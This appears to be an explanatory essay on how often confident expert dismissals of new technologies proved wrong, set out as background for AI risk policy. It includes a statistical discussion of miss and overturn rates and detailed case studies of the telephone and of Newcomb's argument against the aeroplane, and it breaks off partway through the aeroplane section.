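# How often confident dismissals of new technologies were wrong, and what that means for AI risk policy

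## What counts as a dismissal, and which rate to measure

A confident dismissal is a public or recorded judgement, made without serious hedging, that a technology cannot work, will find no use or will not last. Engineers, scientists, company heads and newspapers confidently dismissed the telephone, the aeroplane, the home computer and the Internet. All four became transformative technologies, meaning technologies that came into wide use and changed how a large part of society works, travels, communicates or fights. Other people dismissed other devices just as confidently and were right.

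This history matters for policy on artificial intelligence (AI) because governments must decide how far to guard against harms from systems whose future abilities are disputed, and every side can cite precedents. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper sceptical that AI able to do most human work will arrive soon, describes two kinds of expert error. Some experts called flight and spaceflight impossible shortly before they happened, while others promised hydrogen cars, flying cars and moon bases that did not arrive on time. Anyone can add examples of either kind, so it matters how such lists are compiled.

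### Where the famous lists come from

*Spectacularly incorrect predictions made by smart(?) people*, a handout on the University of Notre Dame's website, is typical. Its twenty entries date from 1876 to 2007. In them, a British Post Office engineer says he has no need of the telephone because he has messenger boys, an Oxford professor predicts that electric light will disappear when the Paris Exhibition closes, and the chairman of IBM sees a world market for maybe five computers. The only sources the handout gives are four other lists. One of them, Scientific American's *Use It Better*, is by the technology columnist David Pogue, who included his own 2006 prediction that Apple would probably never bring out a mobile phone.

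Some of the twenty entries are optimistic predictions rather than dismissals. The pilot Eddie Rickenbacker promised cars with folding wings within two decades, and Bill Gates promised an end to spam within two years. The entries were chosen because they failed, and they have nothing else in common.

A much bigger collection, *The Experts Speak* (1984) by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, grew in the same way. Penguin Random House's page for the book advertises a couple of thousand examples of expert error. While the book was being planned, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote a column, *Navasky's Satire*, that passed on Navasky's request for readers to mail him examples of failed expertise. Navasky did not ask for correct dismissals. Choosing cases because of how they ended is called selection on the outcome. Such a book would contain only experts who were wrong even if experts in general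 were right 99 times in 100, so any rate computed from its cases is meaningless.

The handout's entry for 1966 comes from *The Futurists*, a Time essay on life in the year 2000. The essay described housewives shopping by video phone, then reported that sceptics among the futurists were sure remote shopping would flop. The handout attributes the sceptics' opinion to Time and omits the rest. Time also reported that experts almost unanimously expected bacterial and viral diseases to be virtually wiped out by 2000.

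Compilers also copy quotations without checking them. *The Experts Speak* quotes Charles Duell, the US Commissioner of Patents, as declaring in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. Samuel Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, followed the book's source note to a 1981 compilation, *Facts and Fallacies*, which offered no documentation. Duell's actual report for 1899 asked Congress to help improve the patent system and showed the number of patents growing from 435 in 1837 to 25,527. Three years later, Duell said he expected the new century's inventions to make all earlier ones look insignificant (Popik, *Everything that can be invented has been invented*). Garson O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found an 1883 version of the tale about an unnamed examiner, but no significant evidence that the tale was true.

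Fred Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, could trace the five-computers line no further back than the same 1981 compilation (*Our Daily Bleg*). An IBM source attributes it to a misunderstanding of what Thomas Watson Jr. said at a stockholders' meeting in 1953. He said that the company had shown plans for one machine, the IBM 701, to some twenty possible customers, expecting five orders, and had received eighteen. Bott (2005), in *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes*, reported that Kevin Maney of *USA Today* had checked about half a dozen famous technology quotations and found only one to be genuine. The Western Union memo calling the telephone useless as a means of communication, which Pogue prints as fact, is also an invention.

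Other entries are based on real dismissals but get the wording and year wrong. William Preece, the Post Office engineer, gave his opinion of the telephone to a House of Commons committee in 1879, not 1876. His testimony, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009), doubted that the public would adopt it widely and mentioned Britain's "superabundance of messengers". The handout also has the *New York Times* declaring in 1936 that no rocket will ever leave the atmosphere. Astronomy's *Jan. 13, 1920* (2026) dates the newspaper's well-documented attack on the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard to 1920. The editorial's text, in *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums*, is milder than its reputation. It calls Goddard's rocket practicable and promising for the upper atmosphere, but disputes that it could travel beyond.

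Debunking a quotation can mislead, because a false quotation can still express a belief that people held. Watson probably never said the famous line attributed to him, but many of his contemporaries would have agreed with it. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, *Business Week* recalled in 1963 that the prevailing opinion in 1950 was that eight or ten giant computers would satisfy everyone's needs.

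### Four kinds of dismissal

The genuine dismissals make quite different claims, and a discovery that overturns one may leave another standing.

Calling a technology *physically impossible* means claiming that no device could do the job. The *New York Times* did this in 1920 when it said that rockets could not work in the vacuum of space. A single working example, natural or built, refutes such a claim. Proving the claim is far harder because, as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* points out, a proof has to rule out every possible configuration, including those nobody has imagined, rather than just one design.

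A critic may instead dismiss a technology as *impracticable with present means*, accepting that physics allows it but denying that current engineering can achieve it. *'Experts speak' a fun book*, a 1986 review by Gottlieb, cites an entry from Cerf and Navasky in which H. G. Wells, in 1902, could not imagine a submarine doing anything but suffocating its crew and sinking. Such a judgement can be correct when it is made and become wrong once someone develops a better engine or battery.

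Preece knew that the telephone worked and that Americans used it, but he saw no demand for it, at least in Britain. The sceptics of 1966 likewise granted that remote shopping was feasible; they thought women liked to get out of the house and handle the goods. These are claims about people's habits, on which a physicist or an engineer has no special authority.

Finally, a critic may accept that a machine works and that people want it, but still judge it *not worth buying at the price asked*. Critics of the supersonic airliner made this argument. Cheaper production can overturn such a judgement without any new discovery, and rising costs can confirm it.

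Speakers often combine these claims. According to the Notre Dame handout, the astronomer Simon Newcomb made three at once when he called heavier-than-air flight "impractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible".

There is modest evidence that the distinctions matter in practice. Åstebro and Michela (2005), in *Predictors of the Survival of Innovations*, followed 47 products by independent inventors. Analysts at the Canadian Innovation Centre had rated each product on 37 criteria before it went on sale. Three groups of ratings significantly predicted how long a product lasted: stable demand, the price required for profitability, and technical maturity. These correspond fairly closely to the last three kinds of dismissal. Nearly half of the inventions the centre reviewed were consumer goods, so the result may not apply to aeroplanes or nuclear reactors.

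### The miss rate and the overturn rate

People who ask how often experts wrongly dismiss new technologies may mean either of two rates. The miss rate is the share of transformative technologies that experts had confidently dismissed. The overturn rate is the share of confidently dismissed technologies that later proved transformative. The miss rate is useful for judging past experts, but someone deciding whether to believe a new dismissal needs the overturn rate.

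A hypothetical example shows how much the two rates can differ. Suppose inventors propose 1,000 technologies, and 20 of them prove transformative. Experts dismiss 10 of those 20 and 882 of the other 980.

| Invented figures | Experts dismissed it | Experts did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved transformative | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Did not | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| Total | 892 | 108 | 1,000 |

The experts dismissed 10 of the 20 great successes, so the miss rate is 50%. Of the 892 technologies they dismissed, 10 succeeded, so the overturn rate is about 1.1%. Of the 108 they did not dismiss, 10 succeeded, or about 9%. An investor who knows nothing about a proposal should therefore give it a 2% chance of success, then lower that to 1.1% if the experts dismissed it or raise it to 9% if they did not. The dismissals are useful evidence despite the 50% miss rate.

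The miss rate alone could not have shown this. If the experts had dismissed 490 of the 980 failures instead of 882, the miss rate would still be 50%, but the overturn rate would be 10 in 500, or 2%. Any proposal had the same 2% chance of succeeding, so the dismissals would carry no information. If the experts had dismissed none of the failures, the miss rate would still be 50%, but every dismissal would be wrong. Someone compiling famous mistakes would find the same ten quotations in all three cases.

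In general, write *b* for the base rate (the share of all proposals that prove transformative), *m* for the miss rate and *d* for the share of failures that experts dismiss. Then

overturn rate = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)*d*).

A dismissal multiplies the odds of success by *m*/*d*, here 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. It is evidence against a technology whenever experts dismiss failures more often than successes, and the evidence is stronger when that gap is wider.

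To fill in such a table for real technologies, researchers need judgements that experts recorded before the outcome, on failures as well as successes, but such records are seldom available. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) scored old predictions but did not count how many technologies arrived that the forecasters had not predicted. It describes this gap as common in the forecasting literature.

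The Canadian Innovation Centre's files come closer to the evidence needed. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compared the Centre's expert forecasts for 559 product ideas with what later happened. The experts, whose job was to tell inventors whether to carry on, ranked the ideas well but paid too little attention to the base rate. Their forecasts were too close to zero or certainty, and too high overall, which is the opposite of what the famous lists of wrong dismissals would suggest. However, the study measured whether products reached the market, which is far short of changing society.

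### The reference class and the date

The overturn rate also depends on the reference class, the group of past cases chosen for comparison. If the invented experts still dismiss half of the successes and nine-tenths of the failures, the overturn rate is about 0.1% when one proposal in 500 proves transformative and about 12% when one in five does.

One possible reference class is all patents. Someone who dismissed all 25,527 patents of 1899 without reading them would have been right almost every time, but would have shown no insight. Narrower classes have higher base rates of success, even if success only means reaching the market. Åstebro and Michela found that 50 of 561 independent inventions reached the market, about 9%, or between 5% and 11% depending on the corrections applied. They cite an estimate of about 25% for new ideas inside established firms.

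Large successes are much rarer. Of the 1,091 inventions sampled in *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003), 75 reached the market. Of those 75, 60% lost money and six, or about one in 180 of the full sample, returned more than 1,400%. Nothing in the figures suggests that any of the six transformed society.

Technologies that attract public controversy form a third class, which includes AI. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), argued that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert prediction show overconfidence on controversial questions but do not show it on questions where experts have reached a solid consensus. The same distinction probably applies to technologies. A technology tends to become controversial when part of it already works or somebody is spending heavily on it, which raises the base rate. Controversial cases also exclude the easy ones,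 which lowers the experts' advantage. Both effects raise the overturn rate, so the 1.1% from the invented example should not be applied to a live dispute.

The count also depends on whose opinion qualifies. If one sceptic is enough to make a technology "dismissed", nearly every technology discussed in a large, vocal profession will qualify. The miss rate then climbs towards 100% and is little guide to what most experts thought. A single paragraph of *Time*, for example, included both people who predicted remote shopping would succeed and people who doubted it.

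Whether a dismissal counts as wrong also depends on when it is judged. The sceptics of 1966 were right about remote shopping for some thirty years, until online retail proved them wrong, so their dismissal would have been counted as correct in 1985. A dismissal with no time limit can be overturned but never confirmed, so the overturn rate for a fixed set of such dismissals can rise over time but never fall. The fair way to score them is at a stated horizon, such as ten or thirty years, and the useful horizon depends on the decision. A shopkeeper signing a five-year lease in 1966 could safely have relied on the sceptics, but a city planning its shopping streets for the next fifty years could not.

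The eight cases that follow are also hand-picked. Surviving documents for each show what the critics claimed and on what grounds, and together the cases cover all four kinds of dismissal. The telephone, the aeroplane, the home computer and the Internet are standard entries in the lists. Atomic energy is included as a dismissed technology that was dangerous, and cold fusion and the supersonic airliner as technologies whose dismissals proved right. Whether the dismissals of artificial intelligence were right depends on the year. These cases can show how confident judgements go wrong or turn out right. Experts were clearly wrong in five of the eight, but that reflects the choice of cases and can't be used to estimate a miss rate or an overturn rate.

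## The telephone and Western Union, 1876 to 1879

The story goes that in late 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and his partners offered their telephone patents for $100,000 to Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company. Its president, William Orton, refused, asking what use the company could make of an electrical toy. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* tells the story this way and says Orton made the worst decision in American business history. Other versions add a scornful report by a committee of Western Union's experts.

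The committee's report is a fabrication, and the price comes mainly from one man's memory. Orton probably called the telephone a toy, but he had other reasons for refusing it, and about a year later his company had its own telephone business.

### The memo and the offer

The supposed report rejects the plan to put telephones in every city as "idiotic on the face of it". Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which builds on research by the telephone historian Phil Lapsley, found no trace of the text in newspapers from 1876 to 1900 or in any document up to 1950. Richard Levine, an engineer, printed it in a professional journal in 1968. He later said he had combined two versions, one popular among Boston engineers around 1960 and one from the files of an MIT professor. Many copies name Chauncey Depew as the recipient and call him president of Western Union. He was a railway lawyer who never held that post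 and joined the company's board only in 1881.

Different versions of the text also circulate. *Quotes on the Phone* prints one passage as the minutes of an 1876 meeting and a different one as an 1877 memo. KeelyNet's *Report of the Technical Committee To Determine Market Opportunities for The Telephone* (1992), a file from a computer bulletin board, includes a note to readers about not losing heart if others reject their ideas.

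The offer itself has better support. Thomas Watson, who had been Bell's assistant, described it to a convention of telephone veterans in Chicago in *The Birth and Babyhood of the Telephone* (Watson, 1913). He recalled that Orton turned down the patents "somewhat contemptuously", though two years later Western Union would gladly have paid $25 million for them. Wondermark could find no source other than Watson for the $100,000 price. Watson was speaking 37 years after the event to an audience that had reason to enjoy the story, and AT&T, the successor to Bell's company, published the speech.

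Letters from the 1870s confirm that the two sides negotiated, but they conflict on the dates. In *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, Hochfelder (2002) compared the papers of Gardiner Hubbard, the Boston lawyer who financed Bell and became his father-in-law, with Western Union's letterbooks, which hold copies of its presidents' letters. Hubbard's correspondence suggests talks from October 1876 to December 1877, but the letterbooks contain no mention of any before February 1878.

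Hubbard's version is more likely to be right. He was writing to his wife and colleagues at the time. He and Orton also often had the chance to talk in person, and a letterbook would not record any such conversations. If the talks did last a year, Orton's contemptuous refusal was probably one moment in a long negotiation over terms.

### Orton and Hubbard

Some accounts attribute the refusal to a personal feud. Hubbard had spent years lobbying Congress to charter a telegraph company that would compete with Western Union. According to *WU v. Bell* (2010), which summarises an article by the historian Bernard Carlson, Hubbard wanted telegraph stations in post offices and prices low enough for social messages. Carlson thought that Orton's dislike of his old rival may have contributed to the refusal, although the decision also made business sense in the short term. Wondermark makes the stronger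 claim that Orton hated Hubbard.

Hochfelder traced the feud to two sources. George Prescott, Western Union's chief electrician, wrote in 1884 that Orton had found Hubbard "personally obnoxious" and had stopped Bell's experiments at the company's headquarters when he learned who was paying for them. Watson told Hubbard in a December 1877 letter that Hubbard had caused Western Union a great deal of trouble and that the company was determined to "sit down on him". But Hubbard's family letters from 1870 to 1877 describe him and Orton as being on friendly terms, and Orton once took him home to dine with his wife.

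These letters are better evidence of the men's personal relations than a colleague's account written after Orton's death. They don't rule out a business motive, since Orton could have enjoyed Hubbard's company and still not wanted to enrich a man who was trying to break up his monopoly.

### Depew's account and the value of a patent

Depew was actually a potential investor in the telephone. In his 1924 memoir, which Wondermark quotes, he recalled that Hubbard offered him one-sixth of Bell's invention for $10,000. Depew consulted Orton, whom he considered the best-informed electrical expert in the country. Orton told him that it was nothing but a toy, and that if it had any value, Western Union owned a prior patent by Elisha Gray that made Bell's worthless. Gray was an inventor who had notified the Patent Office of a similar device within hours of Bell's application. When Depew wavered, Orton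 came to his house that evening and said Western Union would simply take the business away from Bell.

Depew told this story nearly fifty years later, and one detail looks wrong. He placed the conversation in late 1876, but Wondermark dates Western Union's purchase of Gray's rights to 1877. The toy remark is more credible because Prescott had already attributed it to Orton in 1884. Depew's figure of $10,000 for one-sixth implies a rough price of $60,000 for the whole invention, well below the famous price Hubbard supposedly asked of Western Union.

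Orton's advice concerned patent law as well as the telephone itself. Because a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, Bell's patents were worth buying only if the telephone business was valuable and a court would otherwise keep Western Union out of it. Even someone who expected a great future for the telephone could sensibly have refused to buy them if he thought Gray's claim would win.

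Hochfelder reports that Hubbard, the seller, had doubts too. In January 1878, Hubbard wrote that he doubted whether anyone could make a valuable instrument under Bell's 1876 patents. He thought the valuable features were in the 1877 patents, which Bell had not yet applied for when the talks began.

Both men underestimated the first patent. Its crucial claim covered sending sound by "electrical undulations", and in the 1880s the courts read it broadly enough to give Bell's company a monopoly of the industry. In the chapter *The Holding of the Business* of *The History of the Telephone*, Casson (1910) describes how Western Union's expert, Frank Pope, spent six months searching libraries and patent offices. Pope concluded that Bell's patent was valid, that there was no other way to make a telephone, and that Western Union should buy. The company's officials ignored him. This legal misjudgement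 was more serious than Orton's opinion of the machine, which he soon had reason to revise.

### What the telephone could do

The first telephone to carry speech, in March 1876, worked in only one direction and relied on a wire dipped in acidified liquid. Bell soon replaced it with a design in which the speaker's voice moved a diaphragm near a magnet, generating an electric current. This version needed no battery and could both send and receive, but the current was too weak to travel far. In October 1876 Bell and Watson managed a two-way conversation over about two miles. Users had to shout, and according to American Heritage, Watson joked that the telephone was better suited to developing "the American voice and lungs" than to conversation.

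In 1877 the Bell company leased telephones in pairs, often to connect a businessman's home with his office, so customers could not call whomever they liked. The first commercial exchange, which let any subscriber speak to any other, opened in New Haven in January 1878.

Western Union's telegraph, by contrast, covered the country. In 1876 the company had more than 7,000 offices and 185,000 miles of wire, and it handled nearly 20 million messages. Its newest equipment was the quadruplex, which sent four messages at once over one wire. The Edison Papers catalogue shows Orton and his successor pursuing disputes over the rights to it. Most of Western Union's revenue came from short commercial messages, such as stock orders, that had to travel long distances and arrive in writing. The telephone of 1876 could not work over long distances or produce a written record, and each call occupied a whole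 wire.

Gray, who understood the technology as well as anyone, had reached a similar view. He wrote to his lawyer in 1875 that the talking telegraph was scientifically interesting but had "no commercial value at present". That was correct at the time, but it was a poor guide to what a seventeen-year patent might be worth.

### Competition, lawsuit and settlement

Orton was open to new technology. According to Hochfelder, Western Union spent about $1 million on telegraph and telephone patents during Orton's presidency, from 1866 to 1878. By the end of 1877 the company had bought the telephone rights of Gray and another inventor, Amos Dolbear, and had hired Thomas Edison to improve on Bell's design. It combined their patents in a subsidiary, the American Speaking Telephone Company.

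Edison contributed a better transmitter. In his design, the voice pressed on a piece of carbon, which changed how much current flowed from a battery. Because the voice no longer had to generate the current, the signal was much stronger. For a time, Western Union had both a better telephone than Bell's company and far more money.

Bell's company sued for patent infringement in 1878. Negotiations continued during the lawsuit, but proposed agreements collapsed early in 1878 and again in the spring of 1879. Orton had died in 1878, and his successor, Norvin Green, was still demanding in July 1879 that Western Union own most of any joint company, or at least half.

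The two sides settled that November, and Casson gives the main terms. Western Union accepted that Bell was the original inventor and that his patents were valid, left the telephone business and sold its telephone system to Bell's company. In return, Bell's company agreed to stay out of the telegraph business and to pay Western Union 20% of its telephone rental income for seventeen years. Western Union also kept shares in some local telephone exchanges.

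Historians have usually read the settlement as an admission that Western Union expected to lose in court. Hochfelder points out that the documents they cite, an affidavit by the company's lawyer and a letter from Green, also assert that Western Union's patent position was strong. The company also had a reason to settle that was unrelated to the patents. The financier Jay Gould had launched a competing telegraph company in May 1879, and its managers were discussing an alliance with Bell's company. The settlement kept Gould from acquiring the telephone and protected Western Union's telegraph business, which earned most of its money. Even so, two Western Union directors thought the terms far too generous to Bell. Some thirty years later, AT&T bought control of Western Union.

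### William Preece and the messenger boys

William Preece's dismissal of the telephone, the best known in Britain, was mainly about labour. Caslon Analytics' *Forecasting* prints the familiar short version of his remark about messenger boys. In the longer version on Elon University's page on telephone predictions, Preece said that Britain had plenty of messengers, while a shortage of servants had compelled Americans to adopt communication systems for domestic purposes.

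Preece told the parliamentary committee that few people had worked with the telephone more than he had, but that he kept one in his office mostly for show. He sent his messages by telegraph or had a boy carry them.

Preece's reasoning was partly sound. Where messengers are cheap, a machine that replaces them is worth less, and Britain did take up the telephone more slowly than the United States. But he treated the telephone as a substitute for carrying notes, when it also let people hold a conversation at a distance. Errand boys' wages and the price of a telephone were also going to change. Preece worked for the organisation that ran Britain's telegraphs, so, like Orton, he had a professional interest in the older technology.

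### Pool's study of telephone forecasts

Not everyone dismissed the telephone. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected predictions that engineers, businessmen, journalists and social scientists made about it between 1876 and the Second World War, and compared them with what happened.

Elon University's summary lists a wide range of forecasts. People expected the telephone to strengthen democracy, let businesses and workers leave the cities, take business from the postal service, help doctors and the police, reduce loneliness, ruin the art of writing and bring world peace. Some thought it would defeat crime, while others thought it would help criminals. Many such predictions are still hard to score because the telephone was only one of several causes. Pool admitted that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

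He found that the best forecasts came from people who combined technical knowledge with a study of costs and markets. Bell is the clearest example. In March 1878, while Western Union was still trying to beat him, he wrote to prospective investors in London describing a system of cables that would link homes, shops and factories through central offices, and eventually connect distant cities. Anyone planning to sell such a service had to consider its cost and who would pay for it. The hopes that the telephone would end crime came mostly from journalists and reformers, not from telephone companies or the police.

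Technical knowledge alone was a less reliable basis for forecasts. John Carty, later AT&T's chief engineer, correctly foresaw wireless telephony in 1891, but he also predicted that a world telephone system would give people a common language and unite them in brotherhood. Other forecasters understood the technology but misjudged its use. Many expected the telephone to bring concerts and news into the home, and from 1893 a telephone newspaper in Hungary did so for more than 6,000 subscribers, but radio later made such services obsolete.

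Pool studied a single technology that everyone already knew had succeeded, so his method can show which kinds of reasoning worked for the telephone but not how often dismissals are wrong.

### How fast it spread and who was wrong

The telephone took decades to become an ordinary household object. The figures below come from Elon University and Macmillan's *New Inventions*. The third column is the US population divided by the number of telephones.

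| Year | Telephones in the United States | People per telephone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | almost 49,000 | about 1,000 | Elon University |
| 1895 | 310,000 | about 220 | Macmillan |
| 1900 | over 1.5 million | about 50 | Macmillan |
| 1910 | 5.8 million (Bell system only) | about 16 | Elon University |
| 1948 | 30 million | about 5 | Elon University |
| 1980 | over 175 million lines | about 1.3 | Elon University |

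Elon University counts nearly 600,000 telephones in Bell's system alone in 1900. Independent companies, which entered the market after Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, probably account for most of the gap between that figure and Macmillan's total. Growth was not steady everywhere. A million fewer American farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920.

Someone who said in 1876 that few Americans would own a telephone within ten years would have been right. Orton's mistake was undervaluing a patent that would last long enough for the technology to improve. Western Union doubted the telephone for little more than a year. Because it could still enter the market, it ended up with a fifth of its rival's rental income instead of nothing.

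Some outsiders remained doubtful a little longer. In 1878 Theodore Vail, who ran the government's railway mail service, resigned to manage Bell's company. History of Computer Communications reports that most people who heard the news were astounded. An assistant postmaster general wrote to Vail that the telephone was a "damned old Yankee notion" and predicted in the same letter that within a year or two there would be more telephone companies than sewing machine companies. That prediction sounds more like a warning about a crowded market than a claim that nobody would want the product.

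The most persistent dismissal came from inside the telephone industry. Broadband Breakfast reports that the sociologist Claude Fischer read AT&T's internal correspondence from the 1890s and 1900s and found that a minority of executives believed the company could profitably sell telephones to farmers, working-class households, and women who wanted to chat with friends. Their colleagues called them "ridiculous dreamers". Many of the company's leaders had come from the telegraph business and thought of the telephone as a tool for short, practical messages. The company changed its policy only around 1907, nearly thirty years after the first exchange opened, when new owners brought in managers from sales and public relations.

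## The aeroplane and Simon Newcomb's proof

Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers of his time, published every step of his case against the aeroplane, so anyone can check where it went wrong. By contrast, we have only second-hand accounts of why Western Union's president refused the telephone. Newcomb's essay, "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine", came out in the weekly magazine *The Independent* on 22 October 1903. Eight weeks later Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina.

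### Newcomb's argument

Earlier that October Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had failed to launch a flying machine with a man aboard. Many people still expected success because they thought humans should be able to do anything a bird can. In the essay, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science* (1906), Newcomb answered that a bird carries no passenger, whereas an aeroplane must lift a pilot, who adds about 150 pounds of dead weight, and use clumsy engines in place of muscle.

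He also appealed to the history of invention. Someone trying in 1800 to imagine the coming century would probably have predicted flying machines, and would have missed the railway, the telegraph and the telephone. Newcomb concluded that people almost never solve a problem that defeated earlier generations until somebody discovers something those generations had not conceived of. Marconi could invent wireless telegraphy only because Maxwell and Hertz had discovered the physics behind it. Newcomb thought flight also needed "a great discovery, not a great invention".

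Newcomb's next objection concerned landing. He accepted that a flat surface, tilted slightly and driven fast enough, could support any weight. But only its speed held it up, so a pilot who slowed down would begin to fall: "Once he stops he falls a dead mass." He thought any engine breakdown would be fatal in an aeroplane, whereas a steamship with a broken engine floats until help arrives.

Newcomb considered the last difficulty the most fundamental. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its volume, and so its weight, by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to support twice as much. He imagined a machine small enough to fit in a watch case that could carry a button around a room. A copy twice as large in every direction might carry two or three buttons but not more than four, and further enlargements would eventually produce a machine that could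 not lift itself. He saw the same law in nature, where the most numerous fliers are insects and the largest is the condor.

The biologist Joseph Le Conte had published a cruder proof in 1888, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reprints. He argued that a flying machine was impossible because no flying animal weighs much over 50 pounds, no machine could match an animal's efficiency, and a machine with its engineer would weigh at least 300 pounds. Newcomb's version is better because it gives a geometrical reason for the weight limit.

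Airships, by contrast, benefit from this law as they get larger, because doubling a balloon's dimensions multiplies its lift by eight and its air resistance by only four. Newcomb therefore recommended that anyone who wanted to travel by air study airships at least 200 feet in diameter and four or five times as long.

Newcomb concluded that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances, and he considered this as completely demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He allowed that people might fly if someone discovered either a material a hundred times as strong as steel and a new force to exploit it, or a way of reversing gravity. The essay does not contain the "utterly impossible" remark that the Notre Dame handout attributes to him.

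Newcomb was much more cautious about the separate steps of his argument than about its conclusion. He wrote that the pilot's weight "may well prove" too much, that the scaling law "may prove insurmountable", and that people "may well hesitate" to say that a machine of any size could carry a man. Because he claimed only that each step may be right, the steps together did not prove his conclusion.

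The date of the reprint makes his confidence more striking. Newcomb signed the book's preface in June 1906 and wrote there that he had revised and updated the essays. In 1903, according to Today in Science History, he had called it "quite likely" in this essay that the twentieth century would see natural forces capable of carrying people between continents faster than a bird. In the book he called it only "not impossible". He kept his case against the aeroplane, although the Wrights had flown 24 miles in October 1905 and the Aero Club of America had published an account of their progress three months before he signed the preface. He may not have seen the account, and many people who had seen such reports did not believe them.

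### Where the proof fails

The faulty step is the claim that the air's supporting power grows only with the area of the wing. That is true if both machines fly at the same speed. The standard equation for lift is

*L* = ½ρ*V*²*SC*,

where ρ is the density of the air, *V* the airspeed, *S* the wing area and *C* the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine that has to support twice the weight on each square foot can do it by flying 1.41 times as fast.

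The Wrights' own figures show how little their machine, the Flyer, needed to fly. In their 1908 article for The Century, they reported designing it for a total of 600 pounds, including the pilot, and then adding 150 pounds of strengthening. On its longest flight of 17 December 1903, it covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a 20-mile-an-hour wind, a speed of 10 miles an hour over the ground and about 30 miles an hour (44 feet per second) through the air. Its wings measured about 510 square feet, close to the 500 that Wilbur had planned in a letter a year earlier.

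At sea level ρ is about 0.00238 slugs per cubic foot, so ½ρ*V*² comes to 2.3 pounds per square foot, or about 1,160 pounds over the whole wing. To hold up 750 pounds, the Flyer needed a lift coefficient of 750/1,160, or about 0.65. This is an ordinary value, since a curved wing can usually reach 1 or more before the airflow breaks away from its upper surface and the lift collapses.

The table applies the same calculation to an imaginary Flyer twice the size and to a real machine that the inventor Hiram Maxim tested on rails in 1894. Maxim's figures come from Chanute (1904), an engineer who advised the Wrights.

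| Machine | Weight (lb) | Wing area (sq ft) | Airspeed (mph) | Lift coefficient needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 750 | 510 | 30 | 0.65 |
| Flyer at twice the size, same speed | 6,000 | 2,040 | 30 | 1.3 |
| Flyer at twice the size, flying faster | 6,000 | 2,040 | 42 | 0.65 |
| Maxim's machine, 1894 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 36 | 0.60 |

The second row is Newcomb's argument, and at that speed the wing probably would stall. The third row is the answer to it. Newcomb could have seen this, because earlier in the same essay he explained that a surface could bear any weight at the right speed, but he dropped the point when he came to scaling. He also knew of Maxim's experiment, in which air alone supported a machine more than ten times as heavy as the Flyer. He noted that Maxim had never followed it up, and took this as a sign that the problem of landing was insurmountable.

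The law still holds in part, because for any one design and type of engine there is a largest size that can fly. If a machine's shape and angle stay the same, the power it needs is proportional to its weight times its speed. Doubling its size multiplies the weight by 8 and the speed by 1.41, so it needs about 11 times the power. Newcomb correctly pointed out that an engine of twice the size would give less than eight times as much. But he never calculated the largest size that could fly, and nothing in the law puts it below the weight of a man.

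Designers can also change the design. Alexander Graham Bell had suggested getting around the law by combining many small units instead of enlarging one. Newcomb agreed that this would work in principle, then joked about harnessing humming-birds and asked how anyone would combine their forces. The Flyer's two wings, stacked and joined by struts and wires, were a modest solution that provided a large area without the weight of a single huge wing.

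The landing argument rested on a bad estimate of speed. Newcomb pictured a pilot travelling at several hundred feet per second, the speed needed to hold up the small, flat, barely tilted surface in his example. The Flyer's large curved wings held it up at 44 feet per second, and a headwind cut its speed over the ground to 14. An aeroplane also glides when its engine stops, trading height for speed, instead of dropping. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides before a gust killed him in 1896, and the Wrights made nearly a thousand in the autumn of 1902. Newcomb discussed Langley, Maxim and Bell but did not mention gliding.

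### What the Wrights added

The Wrights had encountered the scaling law as children. In 1878 their father gave them a toy helicopter in which rubber bands turned two screws in opposite directions. They built larger copies and found to their surprise that the bigger the toy, the worse it flew. Newcomb mentioned the same kind of toy and thought that if a flying machine were possible at all, inventors should look for it in that design.

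By the time the brothers returned to flight as adults, they had a different idea of what was missing. *The Wright Brothers* quotes Wilbur's view, from before their first powered flight, that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines. He thought only balancing and steering remained, and that "all other difficulties are of minor importance". Chanute agreed, and thought Maxim, Langley and the French inventor Clément Ader had all failed with full-sized machines because those machines were not stable enough in the air.

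Lilienthal had balanced by swinging his body, which works less well as wings get larger. The Wrights instead let the pilot control roll by twisting the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose. A movable surface in front controlled pitch. They then found that the steeper wing also met more resistance, slowed down and sank, turning the machine the wrong way. A movable rudder at the back, used together with the twist of the wings, corrected this and gave the pilot control about all three axes.

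They also needed better data. Their 1901 glider had far less lift than the published tables predicted, and recognised authorities disagreed by 50% about even the simplest measurement of wind pressure. So the brothers built their own testing apparatus, including a small wind tunnel, and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles 2½ degrees apart. Once they had their own tables, designing the wings was easy.

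The Wrights argued for months about the propeller. Shipbuilders had only rules of thumb, so the brothers treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and calculated its shape from their tables. It turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved. They built their own light petrol engine because they could not find a suitable one to buy. They succeeded with less power because they used it more efficiently. Their original design carried 75 pounds for each horsepower, compared with 27 for Ader's machine and 22 for Maxim's.

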